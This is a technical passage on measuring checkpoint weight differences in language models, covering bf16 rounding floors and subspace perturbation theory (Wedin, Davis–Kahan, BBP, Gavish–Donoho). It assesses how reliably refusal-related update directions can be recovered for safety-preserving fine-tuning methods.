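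Saving a checkpoint in bf16 can erase nearly half the entries in a weight update. Shiromani reran the OLMo 2 1B DPO stage twice from the released SFT model, keeping an fp32 master copy of the weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the SFT model's, compared with 47.9% for Ai2's own DPO model. Rounding changed the update's leverage, a measure of how strongly its direction affects the model's predictions, by only 3%. An update can evidently keep most of its effect after losing these entries, but Shiromani did not test whether its singular directions survive equally well.

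The simplest check is to count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, warn against using a fixed threshold instead, because the spacing between bf16 values grows with the weight's magnitude. In their comparison of released models, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged.

This count is meaningful only if both checkpoints are in the same format. The OLMo 2 mid-training checkpoint is in fp32, so almost none of its weights would exactly equal a bf16 value, even if SFT had barely changed them. Rounding the checkpoint to bf16 first would fix this.

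Zeros show that rounding has erased something, but not which directions it affects. Altaf estimates that with a simulated rounding floor, matrix by matrix:

1. For every weight in each checkpoint, draw a random error of up to half the local bf16 spacing in either direction.
2. Subtract one matrix of errors from the other to get R.
3. Take the largest singular value of R as the floor.
4. Count the singular values of ΔW that exceed it.

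By Weyl's inequality, adding R to a matrix can raise its i-th singular value by at most the largest singular value of R. If the stored singular value is above the floor, rounding of the simulated size can't have produced it alone. Its direction may still be inaccurate, because rounding can rotate a direction substantially even if it didn't create it.

| Difference | Size relative to weights | Exact zeros | Singular values above floor |
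|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0% (formats differ) | not measured |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 3% |

These are Altaf's figures, averaged over attention and feed-forward matrices. Shiromani reports higher percentages of zeros for the last two stages, 48% and 60%, probably because those figures include the embeddings.

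The size of the update explains most of the pattern. If rounding errors are uniform up to half the spacing between representable values, the typical error is 0.29 spacings. A spacing is 0.4% to 0.8% of the weight, so the errors from two checkpoints combine to roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the norm of the weights. This error is negligible compared with an 8% update but almost as large as the whole RL update.

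Altaf's simulation probably sets the floor too high for the DPO and RL stages. It draws the two checkpoints' errors independently, but a weight that barely moves has nearly the same error in both, so the errors mostly cancel in the difference. Even with that floor, the 3% of singular values above it would be about 60 of the 2,048 in an OLMo 2 1B matrix. A method that keeps six directions, as LoX does, might therefore be safe in most matrices. CSULoRA keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the squared norm, which could easily include some below the floor.

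### What the training taught

A difference can pass both checks and still contain little information about safety. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The SFT update is about 25 times as large as the DPO update, so DPO adds about 0.2% to the squared norm. RLVR adds about 0.1%. Altaf found that the whole base-to-instruct difference has almost exactly the same size and stable rank as the SFT update.

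Altaf's averages imply that the strongest DPO direction is only about a tenth as strong as the strongest SFT direction, so it is unlikely to be among the top directions of the combined difference. A subspace estimated from the official base and instruct models would therefore effectively be an SFT subspace.

The sizes partly reflect the training settings. In Banaei and colleagues' rerun of the official recipe, SFT takes 13,466 steps with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO takes 2,905 steps at one-twelfth of that rate. Developers tune these rates for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's technical report, notes that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Ai2 had used for Llama 3.1.

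A small update can also have a large effect. For OLMo 2 1B, Shiromani found that a small step along the DPO update changes the model's predictions 1,452 times as much as a random step of the same size. The ratio is 563 for RLVR, and between 5 and 6 for the SFT stages of the later Olmo 3. However, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) finds that SFT also brought the largest change in behaviour on a recall test. Out of 400 trials, OLMo 2 7B failed 194 before SFT, 58 after it, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. This test measured recall, not refusal, so it doesn't settle which stage matters most for safety.

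Most of the difference is probably unrelated to safety. Ai2 warns in the card for the SFT model, *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT*, that OLMo 2 models have "limited safety training", and the RLVR stage trains on maths and instruction following. These checkpoints are good for testing a measurement but poorly suited to finding a refusal subspace.

Intermediate checkpoints give a cleaner difference if one stage mainly trained the behaviour of interest and the checkpoint from just before that stage is public. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models with a released checkpoint after every stage: OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Apertus has a separate final alignment stage, which would be a good candidate if its data mostly concern safety.

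The order of the training stages also needs checking. Olmo 3's Instruct SFT stage starts from the SFT checkpoint of its reasoning model, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out. Subtracting that checkpoint, rather than the base model, keeps the effect of training on about 2.3 million reasoning examples out of the difference.

Rounding often does the most damage to the stages with the narrowest content. The two Olmo 3 SFT stages moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their norm and left only 1% of the weights unchanged. The two DPO stages moved them by less than 0.1% and left 67% and 79% unchanged. Ai2 publishes RLVR checkpoints every 20 steps (*OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*), but rounding is usually a bigger problem when comparing neighbouring checkpoints, because they differ even less than the start and end of the stage.

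If the data and starting checkpoint are public, a better option is to repeat the training stage and save the result in fp32, which avoids rounding at the final save. Each of Shiromani's DPO reruns took 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs.

### The checks in order

The numerical cut-offs here are rules of thumb based on the released models above.

1. Record the exact revision of both checkpoints and compute the cosine between their weights for every matrix. For ordinary post-training, a pass is at least 0.99 and higher than for any other candidate parent. A lower value calls for an ancestry test and a documented training history.
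2. For a new training run, keep fp32 master weights and count the weights that never moved. A pass is almost none; in Altaf's corrected runs it was at most about 1 in 100,000.
3. Put both released checkpoints in the same format and count the exact zeros in ΔW. Up to about 3% is a pass. At 10% or more, the result depends heavily on the next check.
4. Simulate the rounding floor. A pass means that every direction the method keeps is above it, in every matrix the method uses.
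5. List the training stages between the two checkpoints and the data in each. To call the difference a safety update, the training in between must have been mainly about safety. An official base-to-chat pair normally fails, but it can still support claims about post-training as a whole.

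## Worst-case bounds on how far the subspace can rotate

Even a difference that passes these checks mixes signal S with noise E, ΔW = S + E, so its top-k subspace is only an estimate of the top-k subspace of S. Matrix perturbation theory bounds the angle between the two subspaces. Its classical theorems hold for every E of a given size, including the worst case, so they require no further assumptions about the training noise.

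Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of S, and σ̂₁ ≥ σ̂₂ ≥ … those of ΔW. The usual measure of the noise is its spectral norm ‖E‖, its largest singular value.

### Stable strengths, unstable directions

By Weyl's inequality, noise E moves each singular value by at most ‖E‖, but it can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle even when ‖E‖ is small. Vu (2010), in *Singular Vectors Under Random Perturbation*, illustrates this with a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix S with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε. E has the rows (−ε, ε) and (ε, ε), so S + E has the rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the top singular vector has turned by 45°, from (1, 0) to (1, 1)/√2.

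The subspace rotates by 45° however small ε is. The noise is tiny compared with S, but its norm, √2ε, is close to the 2ε gap between the two singular values.

### The Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems

Davis and Kahan proved the basic theorem in 1970 for symmetric matrices. Let M* be a symmetric signal matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors uᵢ, and let M = M* + E have eigenvalues λ̂ⱼ and eigenvectors ûⱼ. Subtracting ûⱼᵀM*uᵢ from ûⱼᵀMuᵢ gives

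ûⱼᵀEuᵢ = (λ̂ⱼ − λᵢ) ûⱼᵀuᵢ.

Suppose uᵢ is a true direction that the method should keep and ûⱼ is an observed direction that it discards. Then ûⱼᵀuᵢ measures how much of uᵢ lies along ûⱼ and is therefore lost. It equals the noise linking the two directions, divided by the difference between their eigenvalues. The same noise causes a greater loss when the eigenvalues are close, which is why the gap is in the denominator.

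The theorem combines all such pairs. Let the columns of U be the k true eigenvectors to keep, and let sin Θ be the diagonal matrix of the sines of the principal angles between the true and observed subspaces. If the k true eigenvalues lie in an interval, and every discarded eigenvalue of M is at least g outside it, then

‖sin Θ‖ ≤ ‖EU‖/g ≤ ‖E‖/g.

The left side is the sine of the largest principal angle.

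Weight updates are not symmetric and often not square, so they need the version that Wedin proved in 1972. As *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) explains, it has a separate noise term for the left and right subspaces, and its gap is between singular values. Let U and V hold the top k left and right singular vectors of S, and let Û and V̂ hold those of ΔW. Chen and colleagues prove that if ‖E‖ < σ_k − σ_{k+1}, then both ‖sin Θ(Û, U)‖ and ‖sin Θ(V̂, V)‖ are at most

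max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖) / (σ_k − σ_{k+1} − ‖E‖).

Here ‖EV‖ is the largest change the noise E can make to the output for a unit input from the true right subspace, and ‖EᵀU‖ is the corresponding quantity for Eᵀ and the true left subspace. Neither can exceed ‖E‖, and both are often smaller.

The proof bounds the errors on the left and right in terms of each other. Let x and y be the sines of the largest angles on the left and right. Multiplying ΔW by the discarded left vectors on one side and by V on the other gives σ_k x ≤ σ̂_{k+1} y + ‖EV‖. The same calculation with left and right swapped gives σ_k y ≤ σ̂_{k+1} x + ‖EᵀU‖. The larger of x and y is therefore at most max(‖EᵀU‖, ‖EV‖)/(σ_k − σ̂_{k+1}). By Weyl's inequality, σ̂_{k+1} is at most σ_{k+1} + ‖E‖, which gives the denominator in the theorem.

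Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put the gap on the signal matrix alone. For the top k singular vectors on either side, they prove

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖) · min(√k‖E‖, ‖E‖_F) / (σ_k² − σ_{k+1}²).

This bound holds for E of any size, as long as S has a positive gap. The square of the Frobenius norm on the left is the sum of the squared sines, so the overlap is 1 − ‖sin Θ‖²_F/k. If S has rank k, σ_{k+1} should be 0. The paper's printed convention sets its square to −∞, which would make the bound zero and must be a slip.

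### A rank-one example

Take a large n × n matrix with a single signal direction of strength θ, so S = θuvᵀ. Let the entries of E be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Then ‖E‖ is about 2, but ‖Ev‖ and ‖Eᵀu‖ are only about 1 because u and v do not depend on E. Wedin's bound on the sine is therefore 1/(θ − 2).

The typical sine is 1/θ because ΔW maps v to roughly θu plus a random vector of length 1, which is almost perpendicular to u.

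| Signal θ | Wedin's bound | Yu and colleagues' bound | Typical sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.33 | above 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | above 1 | 0.33 |

At θ = 10, Wedin's theorem guarantees an angle of at most 7°, close to the typical 6°. At θ = 3, it only guarantees that the sine of the angle is at most 1, which is true of every angle, even though the typical angle is only 19°. Below θ = 2, the theorem doesn't apply, but part of the direction may still be recoverable.

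The bound of 1 at θ = 3 is still correct for the worst case. Suppose E reduces the signal's strength from 3 to 2 and adds a second direction, also of strength 2, that is orthogonal to the signal on both the left and the right. Then ‖E‖ = 2 and ‖Ev‖ = 1, as before, but the two directions are equally strong, so either could be the top singular vector. Random noise would almost never produce such an E, but a worst-case bound must cover it.

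### Directions can swap while their span stays put

The only gap that appears in these bounds is the one at the cut, σ_k − σ_{k+1}, so gaps among the kept directions don't matter. For example, if S had a third direction of strength 0.1 and the noise in Vu's example were unchanged, the top singular vector would still turn by 45°, but the plane spanned by the top two wouldn't move. A top-2 method would therefore recover the correct subspace, while half the squared length of a top-1 method's estimate would lie off the true direction.

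This kind of mixing within a shared subspace is also the main explanation that *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives for its seed-dependent autoencoder features.

If the cut falls between two close singular values, noise can replace the last direction kept with one from below the cut. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) describes this happening during training: as the gap closes, the edge direction changes, which makes the whole subspace appear to rotate. The paper also points out that the Davis–Kahan bound depends only on the size of the gap, whether noise or a weaker signal lies below it.

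If such a swap replaces one of six directions with one orthogonal to the original subspace, the largest principal angle is 90° but the overlap is still 5/6, or about 0.83, so both are worth reporting.

Real updates have few large gaps between singular values at which to cut. Altaf finds a few strong directions followed by a slowly decaying tail that holds most of the squared norm. An 896 × 896 query matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 singular values between σ̂₁ and 0, so the average gap is about 0.1% of σ̂₁. If ‖E‖ were 1% of σ̂₁, it would be nine times the average gap. Moving the cut within the tail wouldn't help much.

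The gaps between the largest singular values are wider, but still small. For the SFT update of this model, Altaf reports an average stable rank of 0.097 of full rank, or 0.126 without the top direction. Removing one direction hardly changes the total squared norm, so the first figure divided by the second is roughly (σ̂₂/σ̂₁)². This suggests that the second singular value is 85% to 90% of the first, so even a top-1 subspace has a gap of only 10% to 15% of σ̂₁. The estimate is rough because the reported figures are averages over many matrices.

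LoX, LSSF and CSULoRA all choose the number of directions by rules that don't consider the gap. A user could instead cut at the widest observed gap. But noise can shift the singular value on each side of the gap by up to ‖E‖, so an observed gap narrower than 2‖E‖ might not exist in S.

The same limit applies to theoretical work on safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) considers a "sensitive subspace", spanned by the top d eigenvectors of a matrix F that changes as fine-tuning moves the parameters. If F changes by at most L per unit of movement, then after a movement of length t the projector onto this subspace changes by at most 2Lt/Λ, where Λ is the gap between the d-th and (d + 1)-th eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues are close, the bound becomes uninformative after very little fine-tuning.

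### What needs no gap

Weighting directions by their strength, as Safe LoRA's C does, avoids the need for a gap. C is ΔWΔWᵀ divided by a number, and multiplying out ΔWΔWᵀ gives

ΔWΔWᵀ − SSᵀ = SEᵀ + ESᵀ + EEᵀ,

so the error is at most 2σ₁‖E‖ + ‖E‖². No gap appears. In Vu's example with ε = 0.01, the top-1 projector changes by 0.71, while this weighted matrix changes by 0.028, or about 3% of its norm.

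Lai and Mangoubi (2024), in *Singular Subspace Perturbation Bounds via Rectangular Random Matrix Diffusions*, give a formula that covers both cases. They give direction i the weight γᵢ² and add Gaussian noise of variance T to every entry. The expected squared error is then at most a constant times

T · Σ (γᵢ² − γⱼ²)²/(σᵢ − σⱼ)²,

summed over pairs with i ≤ k and j > i. A hard projector has weights of 1 and 0, so a pair on either side of the cut contributes 1/(σᵢ − σⱼ)², which is huge if the gap is small. With γᵢ = σᵢ, a pair contributes (σᵢ + σⱼ)², because the gap cancels.

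The direct expansion of ΔWΔWᵀ proves that weighting works without gaps. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it assumes that each of the top k gaps is several times the noise norm. Setting the weights beyond k to zero makes the result depend on the gap again, because the pair on either side of the cut no longer cancels.

Weighting doesn't remove the noise either. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the error bound is 16, which exceeds the norm of SSᵀ, 9. The bound also covers the matrix as a whole, so it can be small even if the weak directions are badly wrong.

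Some uses of a hard cutoff don't need a gap. Drineas and Ipsen (2018), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need a Singular Value Gap*, prove that

‖(I − ÛÛᵀ)S‖ ≤ σ_{k+1} + 2‖E‖.

The left side is the size of the strongest part of the signal that the estimated subspace misses. The true subspace already misses a part of size σ_{k+1}, so the estimate is worse by at most 2‖E‖. Noise can swap two directions only if they have similar strength, so a swap loses little of the signal.

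This is reassuring for a user who wants to compress an update, but much less so for one who wants to protect refusals. Of two equally strong directions, one might matter for refusing harmful requests and the other for writing bullet points. Choosing the second instead of the first would leave the approximation error almost unchanged but protect the wrong behaviour.

### Sharper bounds for random noise

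The most damaging noise in the rank-one example weakened the signal and created a competing direction at the same time. Random noise is unlikely to align this way, and several theorems use this fact, assuming that S has low rank r.

Vu considers n × n matrices with noise entries of ±1, for which ‖E‖ is about 2√n. Wedin's theorem guarantees a small angle in this case only if the gap is several times √n. Vu proves that a gap of order √(r log n) is enough if the top singular value is at least n/√(r log n).

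O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random Perturbation of Low Rank Matrices*, explain the improvement by a heuristic. A signal of rank r acts on only r dimensions, so the noise that matters should behave like an r-dimensional matrix, not an n-dimensional one. For independent, bounded noise entries with mean zero, their bound on the top direction is

sin θ₁ ≤ C(√r/δ + ‖E‖/σ₁ + ‖E‖²/(σ₁δ)),

where θ₁ is the angle, δ = σ₁ − σ₂, and C is a constant that depends on the noise and the required confidence. The first term comes from noise that mixes the signal directions with one another. It is divided by the gap, but it's small. The second comes from noise outside the signal's dimensions, which has to compete with the full strength σ₁. O'Rourke and colleagues are not sure that the third term is necessary.

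They also ran a simulation with n = 400, a rank-2 signal, σ₁ = 200 and a gap of 8. The noise norm is about 40, so the classical bound is useless. The new bound is useless here too, because its third term is 40²/(200 × 8) = 1. The measured sine was still below 0.2 with high probability. The new bound's advantage is in how it scales. *Matrix Perturbation* (Bhardwaj and Vu, 2023) considers a signal of fixed rank with entries of ordinary size, and standard Gaussian noise. As n grows, the gap needs to be of order √(log n) instead of √n. For n = 4,096 these are about 3 and 64, before constants.

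Wang (2024), in *Analysis of Singular Subspaces Under Random Perturbations*, extends the result to whole subspaces. For an m × n matrix and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the sine of the largest angle is at most a constant times

τ√k · √(r + log(m + n))/(σ_k − σ_{k+1}) + ‖E‖/σ_k,

provided the gap is at least τr√(r + log(m + n)). If k = r, the first term disappears.

Wang also gives a version for noise of any structure, with explicit constants. It needs a limit B on ‖E‖ and a limit L on ‖UᵀEV‖, where U and V here hold all r signal directions. If the gap is at least 2L and k < r, the sine is at most

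2√k(L/(σ_k − σ_{k+1}) + 2B²/(σ_k(σ_k − σ_{k+1}))) + 2B/σ_k.

Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 update has two signal directions of strength 50 and 48.5, with random noise of norm 2. Wedin's theorem doesn't apply to the top direction, because the gap of 1.5 is smaller than the noise. With L = 0.1, Wang's bound on the sine of the rotation angle is 0.43. The typical sine would be about 0.02, so the bound is loose, but it rules out a complete swap of the two directions.

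The Gaussian theorem is much less useful for computing numerical bounds. For a rank-10 signal in a matrix of this size, its explicit version requires a gap more than 600 times the noise norm, even with the most favourable choice of its free parameters. With a gap that large, Wedin's theorem already guarantees a tiny angle. Wang says optimising the constants was not the aim.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the constants. Nobody knows how much of the tail in Altaf's spectra belongs to S. If most of it does, r is close to n and the advantage disappears. The noise E also has to be unrelated to the signal. The most general results from O'Rourke and colleagues don't require E to have independent entries, but they do require xᵀEy to be small with high probability for any fixed unit vectors x and y. Training noise may well violate this, because signal and noise both come from gradients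 on the same model and similar text, so they could favour the same directions.

### What a user with one difference can compute

Wedin's theorem is easy to apply when both matrices are known. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies it to a model's weights before and after a training step, so E is the difference between the two. But a user with one checkpoint difference knows ΔW and neither S nor E.

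It helps to reverse the roles and treat S as a noisy version of ΔW. The gap in Wedin's theorem is then the observed one, ĝ = σ̂_k − σ̂_{k+1}. If ‖E‖ is smaller than ĝ, the sine is at most

‖E‖/(ĝ − ‖E‖).

The only unknown left is ‖E‖. To guarantee a sine of at most s, ‖E‖ must be no more than ĝs/(1 + s). For an angle of at most 30°, this noise tolerance is a third of the observed gap ĝ. A user can compute the tolerance for every matrix and every candidate k without retraining.

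Assuming that the signal S has rank k improves the bound to ‖E‖/σ̂_k, because the singular values of S after the k-th are then zero. But the assumption also means that the noise norm ‖E‖ is at least σ̂_{k+1}, because no matrix of rank k is closer than that to ΔW in spectral norm. The bound is therefore at least σ̂_{k+1}/σ̂_k.

In the rank-one example with θ = 3, the top two observed singular values are about 3.33 and 2. Their ratio, 0.60, gives a tighter bound than Wedin's, which is 1. For the top direction of Altaf's SFT update, the ratio would be 0.85 to 0.9, so even in the best case the bound would allow an angle of about 60°. In the slowly decaying tail, neighbouring singular values are almost equal, and the bound would allow nearly 90°.

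ΔW does not give an upper bound on ‖E‖, because even the strongest direction in ΔW could be noise. Simulating rounding errors captures only one part of E, and usually not the part that comes from the seed or the data sample.

One rerun would help estimate the size of the noise. Since ΔW₁ − ΔW₂ = E₁ − E₂, at least one of the two noise matrices must have a norm of at least ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖/2. If the noise is independent between runs and roughly Gaussian, ‖E‖ is about ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖/√2. A user can compare that estimate with the tolerance for each matrix.

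## When a direction can be recovered from noise

Worst-case bounds have to allow for the most damaging noise of a given size, but random noise in a large matrix moves the top singular values and vectors by almost the same amount in every draw. Theory can therefore give the rotation angle itself, not just a bound on it. It also gives the signal strength below which the top singular vectors of ΔW carry no information about the signal.

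### The noise edge and the transition

Suppose first that ΔW is pure noise, with independent entries of mean zero and standard deviation τ. Let p and q be the lengths of its shorter and longer sides, and let c = p/q. When p and q are large, the Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the singular values fill the range from τ(√q − √p) to τ(√q + √p). The top of this range is the noise edge. We measure all strengths in units of τ√q, so the edge is 1 + √c, which is 2 for a square matrix and 1.38 for the 128 × 896 key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

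Adding one signal direction of strength θ to the noise E gives ΔW = θuvᵀ + E. The largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise spectrum until θ passes a critical strength, then separates from the rest. This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition, after the mathematicians who proved it for covariance matrices in 2005.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give the exact limits for rectangular matrices. The signal is detectable if θ > c^{1/4}. In that case:

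- the observed singular value is σ̂ = √((1 + θ²)(c + θ²))/θ
- the squared cosine between the true and observed singular vectors on the shorter side is 1 − c(1 + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + c))
- on the longer side it is 1 − (c + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1)).

Below the threshold, σ̂ is at the edge and both cosines are zero. In the original units, the threshold is τ(pq)^{1/4}. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) uses this form and argues that limits for large matrices suit language models because their layers are often thousands of units wide.

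The threshold comes from an equation for the singular values of ΔW. A number z above the edge is a singular value of ΔW if φ(z)φ̃(z) = 1/θ². Here φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − t²) over the p noise singular values t, and φ̃(z) is the same average after adding q − p zeros to the list. The left side grows as z falls towards the edge, but it never exceeds 1/√c. If θ is below c^{1/4}, then 1/θ² is larger than 1/√c, so the equation has no solution and ΔW has no singular value above the edge.

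For a square matrix the formulas shrink to σ̂ = θ + 1/θ and a squared cosine of 1 − 1/θ².

| Signal θ | Observed σ̂ (edge: 2) | Squared cosine with the signal | Overlap between two reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

At θ = 1.2 the singular value is only just above the edge, and the estimated direction is 56° from the true one. Wedin's worst-case bound is informative in this example only when θ > 2, so the random model covers weaker signals than the bound does. It also covers a range where the signal is detectable but the estimated direction is mostly noise.

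If the noise level is known, a user with a single difference can invert the formulas to estimate θ from the observed σ̂. When ΔW is square, θ = (σ̂ + √(σ̂² − 4))/2. For other shapes, θ² = (y + √(y² − 4c))/2, where y = σ̂² − 1 − c. In the square case, σ̂ = 2.5 gives θ = 2 and an angle of 30°. Perturbation theory couldn't provide this estimate from ΔW alone, but the inversion requires a much stronger assumption about the noise than a limit on its norm.

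Noise distorts the singular vector on the longer side of a matrix more, because it has more dimensions to spread into there. At θ = 1, the estimated left vector of a value matrix in Qwen2.5-0.5B (128 outputs, 896 inputs) would have a squared cosine of 0.75 with the true vector, and the right vector only 0.43. In an up matrix (4,864 outputs, 896 inputs), the values would be 0.41 on the left and 0.69 on the right. Methods that use only left singular vectors, such as LoX and Safe LoRA, therefore use the less accurate side of the gate and up matrices.

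### How well two reruns would agree

Suppose two reruns share the signal and have independent noise. Each observed direction is then û = au + w, where a² is the squared cosine from the formulas and w is perpendicular to u. The two noise parts w₁ and w₂ point in unrelated directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so their inner product is close to zero. The inner product of û₁ and û₂ is therefore a², up to sign, and their overlap is a⁴. For a square matrix this is

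(1 − 1/θ²)²,

which gives the last column of the table.

At θ = 1.2 both runs contain the same signal, yet their top directions overlap by only 0.09, so a low overlap between reruns doesn't prove that they share no signal. Each run's top direction is closer to the signal than to the other run's top direction. The square root of the overlap estimates its squared cosine with the signal, so an overlap of 0.25 corresponds to a squared cosine of 0.5. For several signal directions of different strengths, the overlap is the average of their a⁴ values, and its square root is an upper limit on their average squared cosine.

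A second run also improves recovery, because averaging the two differences halves the noise variance and so raises θ by a factor of √2. A signal at θ = 1.2 rises to 1.7, and its squared cosine rises from 0.31 to 0.65. A signal at 0.8, which is undetectable in a single square difference matrix, rises to 1.13 and becomes weakly detectable.

Shared noise makes the directions estimated from different runs agree more than their accuracy justifies. *Overlaps between eigenvectors of spiked, correlated random matrices* (Pacco and Ros, 2023) studies pairs of symmetric matrices that share part of their noise. For equal signals of strength θ and a noise correlation of ρ, the overlap is [(1 − 1/θ²)/(1 − ρ/θ²)]². At θ = 2, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises the overlap from 0.56 to 0.73, although neither estimate is any closer to the true direction. Reruns that reuse training rows, or LoRA runs that start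 from the same A matrix, could easily have correlated noise.

The signal might also differ between the runs, for example because the data changed. The expected overlap is then the overlap of the true directions multiplied by the two squared cosines, so dividing the measured overlap by the product of the two squared cosines estimates the overlap of the true directions. *Spike Estimation from Heteroscedastic Noise via Random Splitting* (2026) develops an estimator for this quantity that allows the noise variance to differ between entries. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (2016) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether two noisy matrices come from the same underlying matrix.

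### Choosing the rank

The cutoff for keeping a direction should be above the noise edge, because a direction just above the edge is so inaccurate that keeping it adds more error than dropping it. For a square matrix, the formulas give a squared error of 2 + 3/θ² for keeping the observed component σ̂ûv̂ᵀ as an estimate of θuvᵀ, and θ² for dropping it. The two errors are equal at θ = √3, where the observed value σ̂ is 4/√3, or about 2.31.

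Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, prove that no other hard cutoff does better in large matrices with independent noise of equal variance and a signal of fixed rank. In the original units the cutoff for an n × n matrix is 2.309τ√n. If τ is unknown, the user can estimate it from the median singular value, because half of the singular values of pure noise are below 0.808τ√n. The cutoff is then 2.858 times the median. For other shapes, the factor 2.309 becomes

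√(2(c + 1) + 8c/(c + 1 + √(c² + 14c + 1))),

which multiplies τ√q. For the key and value matrices above, it is 1.64, against an edge of 1.38. The difference between the cutoff and the edge matters in practice. With a cutoff at 2.02 in a square matrix, Gavish and Donoho's worst-case guarantee on the error is 1.4 times as large.

This cutoff minimises the error in reconstructing S, which is not what a safety user needs most. At θ = √3 the squared cosine is 2/3, so an estimated direction exactly at the cutoff is 35° from the true direction, and the estimates from two reruns would overlap by only 0.44. An overlap of 0.9 requires an observed singular value of at least 4.64, or about 5.7 times the median.

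*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) applies the median rule to real checkpoint differences. Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, then kept only the part of each update with singular values above the cutoff. On average, this undid 81% of the damage to other benchmarks while keeping 73% of the gains on benchmarks that had improved and 97% of the target-task score. Averaging the base and fine-tuned weights undid 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the gains. The small singular values evidently do a good deal of harm in these models. Abro and Tahir call them noise, but their tests don't establish that, because small singular values that damage mathematics performance could do so every time the fine-tuning is rerun.

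The median rule fails for a LoRA update. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 4,080 singular values equal to zero, so the median is zero and every direction passes.

It can also fail for full updates if the noise is correlated. Donoho, Gavish and Romanov (2020), in *ScreeNOT*, handle this case by estimating the noise spectrum from the data. The user supplies a generous upper limit k on the rank of the signal. ScreeNOT replaces the top k singular values with values extrapolated from the next k + 1, assuming that the noise spectrum ends in the usual square-root shape. It then solves an equation in the repaired spectrum to find the best cutoff. In a 500 × 500 example with signals of 4, 3, 2 and 1, correlated noise and k = 12, it kept three directions, which an exhaustive search confirmed was the best choice. Donoho and colleagues expect the method to do badly if k is large compared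 with the matrix, so it is risky for updates that might contain hundreds of signal directions.

They also suggest that parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, may be better for counting significant directions. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the analyst simulates data with the same variances but no common factors, and accepts the first direction if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulations. The analyst then tests the second direction against the simulated second directions, and so on. A popular variant shuffles the entries within each column instead of simulating new ones.

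In *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, Dobriban (2017) proves that the shuffling variant reliably selects large components in certain models but misses smaller ones. Shuffling breaks up a strong direction but leaves its squared norm in the noise matrix, which raises the threshold for selecting other directions.

For a single weight matrix, these tools combine into the following procedure:

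1. Estimate the noise. With a rerun, use the singular values of (ΔW₁ − ΔW₂)/√2. Without one, use the median singular value of ΔW.
2. Count the singular values above the Gavish–Donoho cutoff.
3. Repeat the count with ScreeNOT or parallel analysis. If the counts differ, take the smaller one.
4. For each direction that remains, convert σ̂ to θ and calculate the expected rerun overlap on the side the method uses. Drop the directions that fall short of what the application needs.

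Without a rerun, the estimate in step 1 is the weak point. If half of the singular values in the middle of the spectrum belong to the signal, the median measures signal and noise together. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026) avoids this for individual optimizer steps by measuring the noise from differences between parts of a training batch, but states that the resulting edge does not separate signal from noise exactly. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), which uses a median-based edge on full attention matrices, likewise treats the edge as a diagnostic, not as proof that everything below it is noise.

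### What released models show

For thirteen released checkpoint differences, Altaf counts the singular values that exceed the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix of the same shape and norm. The average count per matrix ranges from 22 for the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct model to 243 for Qwen3-8B. For OLMo 2 1B, whose matrices have 2,048 singular values, the average is 137 for the SFT stage, 114 for DPO and 99 for reinforcement learning.

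If the noise were independent with equal variance, these counts would be too low, because giving the Gaussian matrix the norm of the whole update treats all of ΔW as noise. If the signal held half of the squared norm, for example, the edge would be 1.41 times too high. Counts of this size would easily cover the few directions that LoX keeps, but not the thousands that CSULoRA can keep.

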